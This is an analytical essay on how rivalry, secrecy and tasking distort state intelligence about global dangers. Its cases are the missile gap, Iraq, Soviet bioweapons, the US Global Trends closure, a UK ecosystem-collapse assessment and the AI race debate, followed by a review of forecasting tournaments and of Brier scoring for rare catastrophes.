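The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers treat dangers to humanity as dangers to the nation. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity, for human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* justifies this priority by arguing that states depend on one another to survive such threats, so putting national survival first makes little sense.

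He later asked why governments so rarely act on this. His answer builds on the idea of securitisation, in which leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its existence and justifies extraordinary measures. No world authority can do this on humanity's behalf, so the task falls to the great powers. They may act to protect humanity if they agree, but rivals tend to see the threat as coming from each other. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a scheme to preserve the American monopoly. Both governments went on to treat the bomb mainly as a threat from the other side's arsenal.

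Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, focus on ideas about time, because calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time could run out. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power, a question that also applies to a monitor. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is closer to Sears and argues that the strategic culture of rival great powers has heavily influenced how people talk about national security. These arguments concern governments, and an analyst who works for a competitive government might still report honestly. Only the records of particular cases can show whether that happens.

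### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first two artificial satellites soon afterwards. That December, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The fear that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead became known as the missile gap. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file containing an internal review from 1968, identifies the December 1957 figure as the largest in a series of gross overestimates.

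By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compared that forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the agencies jointly | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
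| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. A declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* with the same range records that every member of the United States Intelligence Board, the agencies' joint committee, thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. The members had agreed on an upper limit, but the actual force was far below even the low end of the range.

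Worst-case reading of the evidence explains part of this. Analysts could monitor Soviet test firings, so they knew the missile worked, but they had almost no evidence about how many the Soviets had deployed. In an annex to a later estimate, CIA (1961) acknowledged that its figures for missile strength relied heavily on indirect evidence and on insights into Soviet military thinking. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could not explain why nobody had found traces of such a workforce. But spy planes had not covered large areas of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production, so the estimators decided that the missiles might exist despite the lack of evidence. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles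 and wait for a better model.

Competition among the US armed services, as well as with the Soviet Union, shaped American estimates of Soviet missile strength. A panel of missile specialists had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August the Soviets had carried out only 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The other agencies accepted that the Soviets wanted a substantial force, but not one that could win a nuclear war with tolerable losses. The Air Force insisted that they were seeking decisive superiority. The estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter found supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, whose own bombers and missiles would be the natural answer to a Soviet build-up, forecast 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy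 forecast 200.

Secrecy delayed the correction, mainly by keeping agencies from checking one another. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites but did not share the supporting data with the committee responsible for assessing them. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the data from his own service. Once the committee's analysts had the list, they reviewed about 95 locations and could confirm only the known test range. It is less clear that secrecy kept out useful public criticism, since the columnist Joseph Alsop and several senators were pushing for greater alarm.

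Secretly collected evidence ended the dispute. An American satellite returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent. In September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented, at about 50. It also gave a joint forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. The same institutions made a good forecast once they had good evidence, which nobody outside government could have collected at the time.

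The missile gap case offers little evidence that political leaders pressed analysts for the estimates they wanted. President Eisenhower's defence secretary told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, so the alarming estimates were inconvenient to the administration. CIA reviewers noted that the administration's defenders and critics both used the secret estimates in public debate, although the public could not read them in full.

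### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had prepared this assessment in about three weeks, while Congress was considering whether to authorise a war. After the invasion in March 2003, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

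The US assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002 fits the pattern of worst-case reading. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear work was further advanced than Western analysts had believed, and the analysts did not want to underestimate it again. When they found little evidence of weapons in 2002, many took this as a sign of skilful concealment. Most agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for another purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all. The dissenters were right, but the majority's view became the assessment's main judgement.

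Secrecy mattered more than tasking, which played little part because Iraq was already near the top of the agencies' priorities. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts could not question him directly. His account was false, and doubts about him did not reach many of those who relied on it. The agencies also published a shorter version of the estimate that dropped many of its caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

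The official inquiries into pre-war intelligence on Iraq disagreed less about politicisation than the public argument suggests. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004, and a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb in 2005, found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgements. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements and said they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence. In 2008 the Senate committee concluded, over the objections of most of its Republican members, that administration officials had often presented the intelligence with more certainty than it deserved. The inquiries therefore provide stronger evidence of politicisation in officials' public statements than in analysts' assessments.

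United Nations inspectors did better on the nuclear question. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. This is encouraging for analysis that serves more than one state, but the inspectors had a legal right to enter Iraqi sites, which a non-profit would not have. Their finding also did not prevent the war, which began within two weeks.

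### Soviet biological weapons

Western services made the opposite error with Soviet biological weapons, underestimating a programme that could have endangered people everywhere. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories. Western services suspected violations but did not grasp their scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, later described a programme employing tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

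Western analysts underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme even though the Soviet Union was the West's main adversary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that services always exaggerate a rival's strength. A plant that makes anthrax for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines, and this difficulty of detection explains much of the error. Low priority may also have contributed. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and officials who thought them of little military use could easily assume that Soviet planners agreed. This offers some support for the tasking mechanism, though the technical obstacles alone might have produced the same error.

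A false worst-case assumption about the United States helped to sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme, which made everyone less safe. Alibek recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really stopped their own programme, and they justified their work as a response.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence analysts soon suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, considered their explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet collapse he led a team that visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed in 1994 that they were in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. An independent scientist supplied the best public proof of a leak, but only after the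 state hiding the evidence had ceased to exist. A monitor working from open sources in 1980 might well have accepted the Soviet explanation.

### The closure of Global Trends

The clearest recent dispute about politicisation concerns Global Trends, the American report that most resembled what an independent monitor might publish. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which brings together the views of all the US intelligence agencies, had issued it every four or five years since 1997. Each edition was public and looked fifteen to twenty years ahead. The NIC said the report was meant to help policymakers and citizens prepare for a range of possible futures.

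In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report, and cancelled the edition already in draft. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused "deep state" elements of using the group to push a partisan agenda. ODNI said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities.

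Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the Global Trends report had ever pursued a political agenda. Other former officials told The New York Times that its treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays both accounts. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, argued in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that hardly any other intelligence product was so detached from current policy debates. He pointed out that earlier editions had identified the possibility of a global pandemic, and that they described problems without recommending solutions.

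The accusation combines two complaints, that the draft broke analytic standards and that it disagreed with the president's priorities. The first would be a serious fault, but a forecast for the 2040s need not agree with a president's priorities. ODNI's fact sheet gives no example from the draft, so readers cannot test the charge. A long-range report does involve political judgement, though, because somebody has to decide which trends deserve a chapter. The think tanks, academics and business leaders thanked in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* widened the range of advice but did not guarantee that it was balanced. Sullivan, who had served the previous administration, also had reason to defend its analysts.

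This is a case of politicisation, either by the analysts or by their director, and has little to do with foreign rivalry. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had already described this mutual suspicion in June, when Gabbard tightened the review of National Intelligence Council assessments. A month earlier, she had dismissed the council's two most senior officials after an assessment reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang.

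Other changes in the same period better support the tasking mechanism. The fact sheet that announced the end of Global Trends also announced cuts to the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, on the ground that global health issues fall well outside ODNI's core mission, and a shift in the agencies' research arm from long-term concepts to near-term problems. Climate change had disappeared from the annual threat assessment that March. Asia Times reported that Senator Angus King asked why, given that it had appeared in all 11 previous reports. According to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025), Gabbard replied that she had concentrated on the most extreme and direct threats to national security and had not told anyone to avoid the subject. The US Intelligence Community (2026) again limited its assessment to the most direct and serious threats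 to the United States, mainly over the next year. Slow global dangers will tend to fall outside that scope, although an elected government is entitled to choose it.

In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products that he said had failed to stay independent of politics. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) argued that the retractions were themselves political. Former officials who read the three products that the CIA released found no bias or poor workmanship in them, and suggested that they "simply reflected the policy priorities of past administrations". If so, work that one president requests as a matter of routine can look partisan to the next, and analysts who study slow-moving dangers will face this risk whenever a new president takes office.

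The disruption also affected intelligence sharing within government. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the NIC in 2025 and had resumed work on only some of them by November 2026. Gabbard resigned in June 2026. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, the former CIA official O'Neill (2026) wrote that the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director suggested the office was serving a more political function.

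### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

British intelligence officials took on a kind of danger that the Americans were dropping. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) warns that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse (an irreversible loss of function). The assessment expresses high confidence in that judgement but low confidence in the timing. It reports a "realistic possibility" (a chance of about 40% to just under 50%) that some systems, such as the coral reefs of South East Asia and the northern forests, will start to collapse from 2030. It forecasts that failed harvests, migration and conflict over water and farmland will follow.

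The 14-page document came from the environment department, though the BBC's *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns* reported that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees the security services, had put it together. Its stated aim was to support national security planning by identifying risks to the UK. Its three questions were all about UK national security, and it ranked ecosystems by their importance to Britain. Much of the analysis would be just as useful in Nairobi or Dhaka, but the questions did not cover what ecosystem collapse would mean for people there.

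In the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026), Lieutenant General Richard Nugee, who wrote an earlier climate review for the Ministry of Defence, defended this approach. He told MPs that because every country faces different effects, a national assessment is easier to make and more relevant to its readers. Another witness, Laurie Laybourn of the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative, a think tank, said that nobody had yet presented world leaders with a global security assessment of climate change and nature loss. The social scientist Sarah Redicker warned that when Western countries treat such problems as security threats, they often focus on borders and migration, while other countries may care more about protecting vulnerable people. These answers support the tasking mechanism more directly than the evidence from the missile gap or Iraq, because each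 government can competently assess its own share of a danger while none assesses the whole.

The government had planned to publish the document in October 2025 but released it on 20 January 2026, after Ruth Chambers of Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, made a freedom of information request. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* noted reports that Downing Street had delayed it. The government denied any delay and told The Ecologist, for its article *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*, that it had published the document once its analytical and clearance processes were complete.

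Journalists who saw a longer version found that the published one left out some of the most alarming passages. According to ITV News' *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash*, the full text mentioned anthrax and possible "mass mortality" events as frozen ground thaws. It also warned that shrinking Himalayan glaciers would almost certainly raise tension between China, India and Pakistan and increase the threat of a nuclear exchange. Geographical reported that The Times had found a passage predicting that people fleeing degradation in the Congo basin and the Himalayas would make European politics more polarised and populist.

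The omissions have several possible explanations. Ministers may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or diplomats may have objected to a public forecast of nuclear war among three governments Britain has to deal with. Nugee thought an editor might just have wanted a readable summary. His own report for the ministry ran to 120 pages and never appeared in full, but he considered the published synopsis accurate. The former Green MP Caroline Lucas took a harsher view in The Nerve, alleging that the government had suppressed a second report as well. Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the full text, so secrecy is the best-supported mechanism here. Secrecy also affects the quality of the science. Redicker wanted to see the evidence behind the stronger claims about impacts and dates, and *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton,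 2026) recorded that some organisations welcomed the assessment but had concerns about its methods.

Members of the committee had asked to read the full version in confidence and were still waiting in May. Before a debate in September, Green Alliance's *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026) urged ministers to publish it with its scenarios and modelling. Williamson's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reported that the Green Party leader made a similar demand on 9 September. UK Parliament's *Environment Protection* (2026) records that when an MP asked whether Britain would raise the issue at the UN Security Council or NATO, the Foreign Office said only that it chose forums where it could be most effective.

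### The alleged AI race with China

The rivalry argument matters most today in the dispute over whether the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from those of talking about one. Developers in a real race may neglect safety to save time, and the winner could gain alarming power over everyone else. Talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, by making cooperation look naive and persuading the other side that it must compete.

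Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that American scientists in the Second World War believed they were racing a German atomic bomb programme that was far behind, and that the United States led the Soviet Union in ICBMs during the supposed missile gap. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national sprint towards AI that surpasses humans, and that American claims of such a sprint could help to cause one.

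People who think the race is real have substantial evidence too. In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to leading American systems at a much lower reported cost. US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 threat assessment that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power. Supporters of racing also argue that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down for safety. They worry that a country that waits for proof of a rival's intentions may find out too late, which is reasonable given the history of Biopreparat.

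Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for competition between companies and competition between governments. Chinese and American companies plainly compete for customers, chips and military contracts, but that doesn't mean China's leaders have ordered an all-out effort to build superhuman AI whatever the risk. American analysts made a similar leap in the 1950s when they inferred from a working missile that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers. Outsiders can follow published models, chip purchases and data-centre construction, but they might find an order from the leadership as hard to detect as the Soviet decision of 1958.

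American foreign intelligence agencies are assigned to watch other countries, and the law restricts what they may collect about Americans, which creates a difficulty that did not arise in the missile gap. If a company in California were close to losing control of a dangerous system, these agencies would be poorly placed to notice, while a Chinese service that noticed might report it mainly as a sign of American progress. An independent monitor could ask the same questions about laboratories in both countries, though it would still have to persuade both to answer.

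### What state services do well

Belief in the missile gap ended because a government had satellites and a spy, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme because they could protect a defector. From November 2021 American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine, and they released unusually detailed intelligence before it began in February 2022. Commercial satellite pictures showed the troops, but many observers still thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing. France's chief of defence staff later acknowledged that the Americans had been right and that French services had expected the damage to Russia to deter him. The successful warning came from watching a rival closely for decades, although American analysts wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

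State services also face overseers with legal powers, as British ministers found with freedom of information law. In November 2026 Democrats in Congress were preparing investigations into the Trump administration's handling of the spy agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Representative Jim Himes said there was evidence that analysts hesitated to write about subjects they thought might be controversial. Such oversight can be slow and partisan, and it depends on information that the agencies control. Banco and Landay reported that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

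Rivals can make each other safer by watching each other. After the satellite pictures of 1961, American experts concluded that Soviet ICBMs could not support an adequate first strike, which removed one reason for panic. In arms control agreements of 1972, the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that each used to check on the other. A monitor that publicly exposed how such systems work might weaken this source of stability. But the effect of watching a rival depends on what leaders ask their intelligence services to find. In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later described colleagues sending alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

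### How often distortion occurs

These cases cannot show how often state intelligence goes wrong. Historians and inquiries return to the missile gap and Iraq because the errors were large and had serious consequences. Governments do not convene commissions when an estimate proves roughly correct, and services often keep their successes secret to protect sources. If a service issues 1,000 judgements in a decade, ten notorious failures are consistent with an error rate of 1% or 40%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a sample of judgements chosen without regard to outcome, and the few who have obtained one have measured accuracy rather than the influence of rivalry.

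American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons but underestimated Soviet biological weapons, so a monitor could not correct for state bias simply by discounting alarming claims. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, because their governments have held inquiries and opened some of their archives. Chinese and Russian services have published far less, but their errors could be just as dangerous to everyone else.

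## Forecasting experiments: can outsiders match intelligence services?

Between 2011 and 2015, the US government funded a large experiment that measured how accurately people could forecast world events. Its most famous result was that civilian volunteers beat professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests, but it is still somewhat encouraging for an independent monitor.

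### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

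The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 95% can expect a worse 0.1825. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point exaggeration. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and forecasters control only the second.

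A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing two groups is fair only if both answered the same questions.

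### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored the experiment. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, IARPA's programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, was a tournament among five teams from universities and industry. The teams had to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts of geopolitical events.

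The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Its volunteers entered probabilities on a website and could revise them as news came in. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes its success mainly to three methods. The project trained people to resist common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), put forecasters into teams and, most importantly, used an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and had them work together.

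The Good Judgment Project reported that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and rival university teams by 30% to 70%, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. IARPA then stopped funding the other university teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so luck does not explain these results well. The better forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Training and teamwork also helped. But the volunteers were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population, so the results do not show that just anyone can forecast this well.

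An independent monitor could copy all of these methods cheaply, but choosing the questions would be harder. IARPA supplied the tournament's questions, and each had to have a clear answer that would become public within months. A monitor has to notice for itself which questions matter, and the tournament did not test that skill.

### Did volunteers beat analysts with secrets?

The claim became public before most of the data now cited for it existed. On 1 November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The source now usually cited is a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer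 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they do not know what data Ignatius had seen.

Goldstein's team compared the project with a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade options that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on the dollar implies a 60% chance. The classified market used points instead of money, and over its lifetime it drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. On the 139 questions, the market's average score was 0.23 and that of the project's best method was 0.15 (lower is better), making the project 34.7% more accurate.

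Critics have found several problems with using this figure to compare outsiders and analysts, most thoroughly in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the forum writers technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) for the research consultancy Arb. The project's winning figure drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment has confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it.

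The way the two sides combined their forecasts matters more. The project's algorithm combined each person's latest forecast, weighted by past accuracy and other traits, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence, because if ten people each estimate 70% for separate reasons, the group has grounds to be more than 70% confident. The classified market did none of this. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

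Another experiment supports the idea that the method explains much of the gap. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, the same participants traded on events and stated their beliefs as probabilities. When researchers used an established algorithm to combine the stated beliefs, the combined forecasts were at least as accurate as the market prices. Combining the analysts' forecasts in the same way might therefore have closed much of the gap.

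It is also unclear how much expertise the market captured. Christian Ruhl, replying to the Arb review, pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. The project's volunteers received gift cards for a year's participation, which may have made them more diligent.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the famous one, though still a useful one. On questions whose answers became public within months, outsiders without access to secret information did about as well as insiders when both used prediction markets, and better when the outsiders had a better way of pooling their views. Secret collection helps most with questions such as how many missiles a country has hidden, which could not be included in the tournament because nobody could have scored the answers in time. The results therefore don't show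 that secret information is worthless.

Evidence from other fields also suggests little or no gap between forecasters and experts. In the best study the Arb reviewers found, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

### How accurate ordinary intelligence reports are

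Analysts spend little of their time in prediction markets, so their written reports are a better test of what leaders receive. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, made as part of analysts' daily work, against events. The reports came from a unit that covers the Middle East and Africa for government leaders, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. In one example, which Policy Options printed with the names removed, the analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

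Both calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and the unit's errors were mostly on the side of caution, such as giving a 70% chance to events that happened more often than that. These results are evidence against the view that state analysts are generally poor forecasters. Barnes had worked for the unit, but he and Mandel scored the forecasts against outcomes that others could look up.

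The Canadian results and the tournament's do not show which group forecast better. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) praised the Canadian study but warned against comparing unlike things. The analysts answered questions that arose in their work, and some of these may have been easy. A unit that gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred wars that nobody seriously expects will score 0.01 on every one that doesn't break out. We could tell whether that took skill only by comparing its scores with another forecaster's on the same hundred wars.

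An American study shows how hard a direct comparison is. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the classified prediction market with 99 forecasts in 41 intelligence reports. Most of the reports used words such as "likely", so five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts' estimates closely tracked their own opinions. The average score for the estimates ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the analyst, so the same reports could look accurate or poor. The analysts' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

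Numerical probabilities in the original reports would have prevented the dispute. Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so these organisations do not know how good their forecasts are. If a monitor publishes dated probabilities, as Sentinel does, outsiders can at least check how accurate its forecasts are.

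Government made little use of the forecasts, even though they were accurate. Samotin and colleagues estimate that finished intelligence reports cited the classified market about twice a year, and its funding ran out in 2020. They interviewed 25 officials and analysts who knew these programmes. Sixty percent mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, including analysts' fear that the new tools would devalue their expertise, and 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Fewer, 48%, mentioned ignorance of how accurate the tools were. A monitor outside government will face the same lack of interest and will have no colleagues inside to argue for its work.

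### Experts and superforecasters on nuclear war

The largest attempt to apply these methods to nuclear catastrophe came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a separate sample of the American public.

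Participants completed two surveys a month apart, and the median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Those with higher estimates often cited weakening arms control and wars involving nuclear powers, while those with lower estimates stressed how long deterrence had worked. Experts judged the danger to be spread fairly evenly across five rivalries, though slightly higher for Russia and NATO.

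The surveys also covered events and policies that might change the risk. The median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear states, would halve the risk, while the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

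There are reasons to prefer either group's number. Superforecasters have shown they can resist vivid stories and stay close to base rates. But they earned their reputation on short-term questions, where predicting the status quo is usually right, and that habit could mislead them about a rare departure from it. Experts know more about command systems and crises, but they may have chosen their field because the danger worried them. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so the medians reflect little of the opinion in places where such a war might start.

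The disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. A 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths means at least 500,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance means at least 100,000. Either figure would justify paying for a communications network. The disagreement matters far more when a monitor has to rank nuclear war against engineered pandemics, or decide whether a rise from 1% to 2% warrants a public warning.

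### Why a good record on ordinary questions is not enough

Waiting to see who is right is a poor way to settle the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of some catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the risk stays constant from year to year. The chance of ten years without the catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, if the second is. Such a decade is likely on either estimate, so it would favour the lower one by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

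An observer who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right would learn very little, even over a long life.

| Years without the catastrophe | Chance of this if the annual risk is 1% | Chance of this if the annual risk is 0.1% | Observer's confidence in the 0.1% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 52% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 71% |
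| 250 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 91% |

It is even harder to test which group's nuclear forecast is better. Spread over about twenty years, the experts' 5% amounts to roughly 0.26% a year and the superforecasters' 1% to roughly 0.05%. The experts' forecast implies a 95% chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe and the superforecasters' a 99% chance, so that outcome would only slightly favour the superforecasters.

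Brier scores are a poor way to compare forecasters on rare catastrophes. The expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error, so if the true annual risk is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses an average of 0.009², or 0.000081, on each yearly question. The forecaster has underestimated the risk tenfold, yet the penalty is only about a thousandth of the 0.08 gap between the Good Judgment Project and the classified market. Over any given decade, that forecaster also has a 90% chance of scoring better than one who correctly said 1%, because the catastrophe probably will not happen. If donors or readers judged a monitor by such scores, it would be under pressure to play down the dangers it exists to watch.

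Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which asked 79 specialists in national security and non-proliferation about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median answer was 20%. No attack occurred in that period, and the estimate may have been far too high, but one decade without an attack does not prove it.

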